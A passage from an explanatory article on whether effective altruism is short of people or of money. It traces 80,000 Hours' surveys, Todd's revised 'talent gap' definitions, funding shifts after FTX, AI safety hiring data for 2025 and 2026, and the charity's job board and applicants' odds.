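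This makes the eleventh employee expensive, but it doesn't fully explain why the post stays empty. The rise costs $55,000 a year more than one ordinary salary, or $165,000 over three years, while the median leader in 2018 wanted $450,000 to give up a junior employee for that long. If a future hire were worth close to that much, the organisation should pay. The argument therefore fully explains the vacancy only if money would not attract the right person, or if the next hire is worth much less than the last one.

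Several of the leaders 80,000 Hours quoted in 2017 made the first claim. One expected higher pay to do little because "the most suitable candidates are also the most altruistic ones", and feared that it would look bad to donors. Another thought that plenty of people could eventually do the work, and that the hard part was learning to trust them and training them. Others disagreed, and one would have raised salaries and spent more on recruiting because many good candidates probably did not know about the jobs.

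In May 2019, Behar proposed replacing the hire valuations with questions about pay. His suggestions included asking leaders how hard it was to fill posts, how their salaries compared with what staff could earn elsewhere, and whether they planned to offer new recruits more. Leaders decide on pay all the time, and anyone can compare their answers with market wages. The results would have shown whether an organisation that reported a shortage had tried paying more.

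### The new definition

In November 2018, Todd revised the idea of talent gaps in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*. He accepted part of the blame for the confusion and said that fields rarely lack talent in general, but do lack people with particular skills. In AI safety, these were machine learning researchers who understood the problem, operations staff able to run small non-profits, policy experts who could work in influential government jobs, and researchers who could clarify strategic questions that nobody had yet framed well.

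A shortage of this kind makes jobs harder to get, because it arises when few people have the skills employers need. Todd estimated that a typical hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire as the average would accept between 3% and 30%, and would still reject most applicants. Shortages could also end quickly. Some posts that would have been hard to fill two years earlier had recently drawn so many good applicants that employers could not choose between the best.

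Todd also stopped treating people and money as opposites. An organisation can be short of both if it has a simple plan that requires many expensive specialists. It may be unable to use more of either if its managers are fully occupied or it has not worked out what to do next.

He kept a narrower definition of "talent constrained" for occasional use. Under it, an organisation is talent constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. In 2015 he had compared a worker's contribution with a donation equal to their salary. The new definition uses the amount the person could donate instead, which is closer to the choice a reader faces.

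This definition has an odd consequence, which Todd pointed out in a footnote. Suppose one organisation needs a chief operating officer who could otherwise donate $200,000 a year, and another needs a community organiser who could otherwise donate $20,000. If each hire would be worth $150,000 a year, only the second organisation counts as talent constrained, even though both need staff equally. The difference comes entirely from what the candidates could earn elsewhere. Todd advised people who meant this definition to state it explicitly.

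The practical advice changed less than the vocabulary. Todd still advised people who could fill one of the specific shortages to make that their first priority, and he rarely thought that they should earn to give. Everyone else could build skills or donate. He asked readers to test their fit through small trials, and to remember that government, universities and companies could employ far more people than effective altruism organisations could.

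### Different causes, different shortages

In his clarification, Todd also warned against describing the whole movement as short of people, since needs differed by problem. Spartz (2018) had made this argument in May in *"EA" doesn't have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps*, with rough estimates for each cause.

| Cause | People needed | Shortage of money |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | about 10 | about $86 million |
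| Animal rights | more than 100 | depends on the donor's views |
| Artificial intelligence | about 50 | small |
| Organisations serving the whole movement | about 20 | depends on the donor's views |

Filling the poverty gap would take 1,720 people each giving away half of a $100,000 salary. In animal rights and among organisations serving the movement, one grantmaker controlled much of the money. Donors who shared that person's priorities would therefore find little left to fund, while those who disagreed might find a lot.

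Spartz was least sure of the figure for AI, and commenters questioned other figures. One pointed out that ending poverty needs far more than ten people, and that the estimate covered only charities close to the movement, leaving out careers such as development economics. Another thought that animal charities lacked staff largely because they paid badly, which would make their shortage of people partly a shortage of money. A third mentioned the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which worked on AI and was short of funds.

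Todd agreed with Spartz that causes differed. He explained that when 80,000 Hours called the landscape talent constrained, it meant that people could generally do more through direct work than through donations, given its own view of which causes mattered most. A reader who put global poverty first could therefore accept every survey result and still reasonably decide to earn to give. The difference between causes also explains some of the conflicting reports from employers, since The Life You Can Save worked on poverty and most of the surveyed leaders did not.

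### The warnings of 2019

Some people read the older pages without seeing the clarification. In April 2019, five months after publishing it, 80,000 Hours placed warnings at the top of the 2017 and 2018 survey reports, saying that the reports might mislead anyone who had not read it. 80,000 Hours added a similar note to Todd's 2015 essay only after a reader complained on the EA Forum about old pages that contradicted newer ones.

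That December the charity went further and admitted in its annual review that it had not made clear enough that high-impact jobs existed outside effective altruism organisations. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* page, which includes this admission, also describes a related misunderstanding about AI. In an informal poll in early 2020, highly engaged members of the movement thought that 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times as highly as its staff did.

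80,000 Hours was reluctant to correct this by saying bluntly that most people in the movement should not work on AI. A similarly blunt earlier post about earning to give, probably MacAskill's 2015 correction, had "created a much stronger meme than we intended".

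## Later surveys, changing funds and the job board, 2020 to 2026

After 2020 the balance between people and money shifted faster than in the years of the early surveys. In July 2021 Todd estimated in *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, up from roughly $10 billion in 2015, though he warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion. Good Ventures accounted for $22.5 billion, and the founders of FTX, a two-year-old cryptocurrency exchange, for $16.5 billion. Committed funds had grown by about 37% a year, while the number of active members had grown by perhaps 14% in the latest year, to about 7,400.

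Todd called the surplus a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with round numbers. In his example, donors employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each, and a fund can pay out 2% a year indefinitely. In 2015, with 2,500 members and $10 billion, wages would have been $75 million a year and the payout $200 million. In 2021, with 7,500 members and $50 billion, wages would have been $225 million and the payout $1 billion. The unspent income would have grown from $125 million to $775 million a year. Todd acknowledged that donors could still invest that money or pay people outside the movement, but they would miss projects that needed staff who shared the movement's outlook. He was describing work on the long-term future and on the movement itself, and was less sure that global health had a surplus.

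Todd concluded that the movement most needed people who could put large sums to good use: researchers with ideas for big projects, managers able to run them and grantmakers able to judge them. He would typically prefer someone well suited to one of these roles to a donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. In 2018, the median leader had valued the loss of a senior employee at only $1 million a year. Jobs supporting these people were also valuable but scarce. Todd counted about 40 on 80,000 Hours' job board from the previous two months, or 240 a year, for perhaps 1,000 early-career members who wanted such work.

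By July 2022, the surplus seemed to have disappeared. That month, Todd (2022) proposed dropping the term "overhang" in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* and admitted that he had helped to spread it. He argued that it implied there was a correct amount of money, whereas extra money is always useful but does less good the more there is. He preferred to talk about a "bar", meaning how cost-effective a project must be to deserve money or staff. When funds shrink, the bar rises, and projects that only just cleared the old one no longer qualify.

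FTX went bankrupt that November. Without its founders' share, Todd's 2021 total falls below $30 billion. He had warned that the company could easily lose 80% of its value, but had also called its success "arguably a huge vindication of the idea of earning to give" and expected the overhang to last at least five more years. Anyone who gave up earning to give in 2021 because money was plentiful had relied on that forecast, which failed within a year and a half. In May 2023, 80,000 Hours published changes to its advice in response to the collapse. It also added a link to them beside Todd's comments.

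### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

The Leaders Forum became the Coordination Forum in 2020 and the Meta Coordination Forum in 2022. Organisers surveyed attendees at each event but published only some of the results, according to the EA Forum's *Leaders Forum* page. The main survey in 2023 dealt mostly with strategy and how to divide resources between causes. A companion survey by Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism is the better source on skills that year. They wrote to 54 AI safety experts and received 19 replies.

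Asked which groups they would like to see more outreach to, the experts put information security specialists first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Many also wanted more senior people, including policymakers with technical expertise. Justen and colleagues cautioned that the sample represented experts well known to experienced staff at the centre, so it had much the same weakness as the earlier leaders' surveys.

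Rethink Priorities ran the 2024 survey with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours and published the results in January 2025. The survey again covered the value of hires, with 25 respondents rating from 1 to 7 how valuable it would be to recruit various skills across the movement over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, and management, policy expertise and media experience also scored highly. Philosophical training came last at 3.0. Generalist research, which had topped the list in 2016, was near the bottom. The organisers chose whom to invite with branding and funding decisions in mind, which may have raised the score for media experience.

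Money was no longer plentiful for every organisation. Rethink Priorities asked each one how large a one-year grant it would request if a new donor offered to fund it until extra spending became half as cost-effective as it was at the time. The requests totalled $86 million, with a median of $5 million. Organisations are likely to ask for more when the donor is hypothetical and has no other uses for the money, but the answers still suggest that many of them could have used more funding well. Respondents also thought the movement should spend about 12% of its funds each year, compared with a median answer of 3% at the 2020 forum.

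Rethink Priorities then asked three questions about the value of a typical hire. For each, respondents had to name the amount of money that would make them indifferent between two outcomes.

| Outcomes compared | Junior, mean | Senior, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the first-choice or the second-choice candidate | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the post or leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1.45 million |
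| A similar person joining the movement or not | $2.04 million | $7.31 million |

The first comparison addresses much of AGB's 2018 objection that the old valuations ignored the runner-up. A successful junior applicant adds about $89,000 for the employer, plus whatever the runner-up goes on to achieve elsewhere. The second comparison is relevant to an applicant only if nobody else suitable has applied. The $89,000 is a mean, and a few large answers raised it above the typical value. The median was $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one.

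The sums for an empty post are far below the 2018 averages of more than $1 million for a junior employee and $7 million for a senior one, but the difference does not show that staff had become less valuable. The 2018 question was about losing an existing employee, who would then do no work for anyone for three years. The 2024 question was about failing to fill a post, and it specified no period.

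The largest sums are also the easiest to misuse. Rethink Priorities reasoned that a project could justify a budget of $2 million if it recruited one typical junior employee a year who would not otherwise have joined the movement. This assumes that the recruit achieves as much as people who already have these jobs. If managers cannot take on more staff, the recruit may never get such a job, or may displace another applicant.

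Several respondents had little confidence in their own answers. They had 30 minutes to complete the survey, and two wrote afterwards that it had felt rushed. A member of the survey team pointed out that differently worded questions had produced high valuations for years, and suspected that if the valuations were misleading, this was due more to respondents wanting to give socially desirable answers than to confusion.

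A commenter on Ball's *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (2025) doubted the gap between employers' first and second choices too. The gap was about a third of the value of filling the post, which would make the first choice working two-thirds of the time as good as the second choice working full time. The commenter argued that employers had seen their first choice do the job but could only imagine how the runner-up would have done. The commenter also suspected that repeating a hiring round with different test questions would often produce a different winner.

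### Hiring and funding in AI safety, 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours surveyed AI safety employers directly in 2025. The earlier surveys had never separated these employers' answers from those of other respondents. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarised the new survey, which Barnes and Todd had carried out among people running leading organisations in the field. These employers struggled to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field. Several thought that one to three years of relevant experience and a short course or fellowship could be enough for jobs outside technical research.

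Job advertisements are less encouraging. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 open roles taken directly from AI safety organisations' hiring systems. Only 11 gave a minimum number of years of experience. Among those 11, the median was four years, and hardly any required two or less.

MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, found a reason for this in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors. Each supervisor could take on only a few before the quality of mentoring fell, so even employers with money looked for people who could work almost alone. They relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision.

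AI was adding to the problem. Experienced engineers could spot poorly designed code from AI agents and correct it, but juniors often accepted it and left others to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. MATS runs a training programme and so has an interest in the supply of trainees, but this finding does not help to promote the programme.

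The advertisements also show which skills employers wanted. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Zurek (2026) analysed the AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours listed between March 2023 and March 2026. Some jobs had more than one skill label.

| Skill | All 3,654 postings | 645 at AI companies | 349 leadership roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
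| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | – | 52% |

The demand for information security at AI companies fits what the experts had asked for in 2023. Leaders in the 2024 survey rated management among the most valuable skills, but only one posting in seven required it. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a field can advertise many research jobs and fill them easily while struggling to fill a few management posts that those jobs depend on. Zurek also suspected that employers filled many senior posts without advertising them.

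A shortage of experienced staff also affects funding. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide made grants in AI safety. Together they distributed hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but he thought they lacked the time to pursue some promising opportunities. A stock-market listing by the AI company Anthropic might bring in far more money than they could handle.

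In 2026, AI safety is shorter of experienced people than of money or applicants. Organisations can still be short of money if grantmakers have no time to assess them or choose not to support them. The field is also small compared with the AI industry, which is growing faster in both money and staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*.

### The job board

A 2018 redesign of 80,000 Hours' job board increased the number of vacancies from about 20 to over 100, and the board soon became one of the five most popular pages on the charity's site. By February 2019 it listed 235 vacancies, according to *Find your highest impact role* (2019). Over that year staff reviewed 20,000 job listings and posted 1,000 of them. At the time, 80,000 Hours spent about a fifth of its job board time on problems outside its main priorities, and listed a significant number of jobs in global health and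 factory farming.

AI took up a growing share of the work. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) shows that the number of AI jobs posted rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. Some of the rise may have come from 80,000 Hours getting better at finding and adding jobs. In mid-2025 a staff member counted 715 jobs on the board, and that September Barnes put the number in AI safety at more than 300. If the total had changed little in between, AI safety made up at least two-fifths of it. The charity currently advertises "hundreds of vacancies" in *Work with us*.

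Staff find jobs by regularly checking a list of employers' vacancy pages and taking suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. A job qualifies if it could help someone work on one of the charity's priority problems or build the skills to do so later. 80,000 Hours normally spends less than a minute on each vacancy if the employer and type of work are familiar. It takes longer over unfamiliar ones and sometimes consults outside experts. 80,000 Hours endorses the jobs it lists but not the employers, and it does not intend the number of jobs in a field to indicate the field's importance.

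In 2025 the charity shifted its focus to AI and raised the job board's bar for jobs in other fields. In July 2026 it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager explained that recent models had improved faster than expected and that AI might transform the world within five years. About 88% of the board's users since the 2025 shift had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI, so few would lose much. The board still lists junior jobs in the excluded fields, mainly because they can teach skills useful in AI work later.

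The manager accepted that work in the excluded fields was more tractable, but thought the urgency of AI outweighed this. People could usually move between causes, because every field needs operations, strategy and communications. However, AI safety employers often want people who already know the field, which can make it harder for applicants to move into it. The manager also conceded that the decision could be wrong and linked to other job boards with broader coverage. One of them, the EA Opportunities Board, has begun listing full-time jobs (CEA, *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*).

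Little evidence connects these choices to the surveys. The charity's selection criteria do not mention the surveys, and the 2026 change was based on AI progress. 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI soon after the 2024 survey results came out, but those results, if anything, supported a broader focus. Respondents wanted about 27% of the movement's resources to go to AI and leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other ideas.

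Surveys may have more influence on which AI jobs the charity recommends. Its career review *Scaling organisations making AI go well* covers chiefs of staff, whom employers had found hard to hire in 2025. It also recommends recruiting as a career, partly because several leaders in the field had asked for expert recruiters. Barnes also manages the board, so he knows what the 38 employers wanted, but that does not show that their answers changed which jobs he listed.

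### Applicants and their odds

Ball had applied for about 25 jobs in the first half of 2025. Each had attracted hundreds of candidates, usually 300 to 400, and one at Open Philanthropy had attracted more than 1,200. Ball argued that the movement had far more suitable people than jobs, and that repeated calls to consider an impactful career could start to look like a pyramid scheme. With 350 applicants for one place, an applicant's average chance of success is about 0.3%, below the 1% to 10% that Todd had considered typical in 2018.

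The average overstates how hard it is for a serious candidate to get a job. One commenter thought most of the 1,200 applications were automated or careless. A staff member at 80,000 Hours had run five hiring rounds there, with 91 to 137 applicants each. The staff member thought many of the 715 jobs on the board received few or no applications from the movement's members. Ball asked for data on such jobs, but the staff member had none because the employers handled the hiring for them.

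Animal Advocacy Careers, which runs a job board for animal charities, had better evidence of a real shortage. Of the roughly 3,000 jobs it published from 2021 to 2024, it classed about 380 as high-impact, partly because they required scarce skills. Employers had to advertise 18% of these again, compared with 2.5% of the others. This suggests some posts were hard to fill despite the number of applicants, though employers with very high standards would produce the same pattern.

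Ball's remedy was for employers to approach known candidates through shared databases before opening a full hiring round. This would save everyone time but miss many good people. 80,000 Hours, which now runs searches for employers, reported in August 2026 that about half of the people eventually hired had never been in its database.

In February 2026, the forum post *80,000 Hours says we need more people* raised the complaint again, asking why strong candidates still struggled to find work. Barnes gave two reasons. Applicants with excellent credentials often lacked the particular skills or the knowledge of AI safety that a job required. A problem could also need more people while the organisations working on it had too few managers to take them on.

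The post's author replied that employers facing a real emergency train people who do not quite fit, as technology companies had done during the pandemic. The author added that if managers were the bottleneck, organisations should spend any available money on middle managers and training. Barnes's first reason is compatible with this, since much of the missing knowledge can be taught. The second is harder to overcome, because the senior staff who would train new managers are already overstretched.

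Another commenter accepted that more people might be needed but objected to how the charity advertised the need. The commenter compared it to a restaurant that promotes a dish across the city and runs out after 50 customers. Even if the advertisement is accurate, the customers who miss out will not come back. The restaurant could avoid this by announcing how many portions it has. A job board could similarly publish the number of applicants and places for each kind of job, much as a commenter had proposed in 2018. Employers hold most of those figures, so 80,000 Hours would need their help.

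### Current advice

80,000 Hours still encourages more people to enter AI safety. It argues in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that the field needs people "across the board", from researchers and entrepreneurs to policy experts and podcasters, and that the best performers achieve far more than their peers. The 2025 employers recommended that people who cannot yet get a job publish their work, meet people at events, and gain operations or engineering experience at start-ups.

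In its 2021 article, the charity advised people early in their careers to consider other options very seriously before earning to give, but made exceptions for those with unusually high earnings or no other job that suited them. Barnes has been more positive about earning to give in forum comments to people who had struggled to find direct work, calling it "a really strong option and indeed the best option for many people". He also suggested that they look for jobs in government, build skills at a start-up, or find a co-founder and start something themselves.
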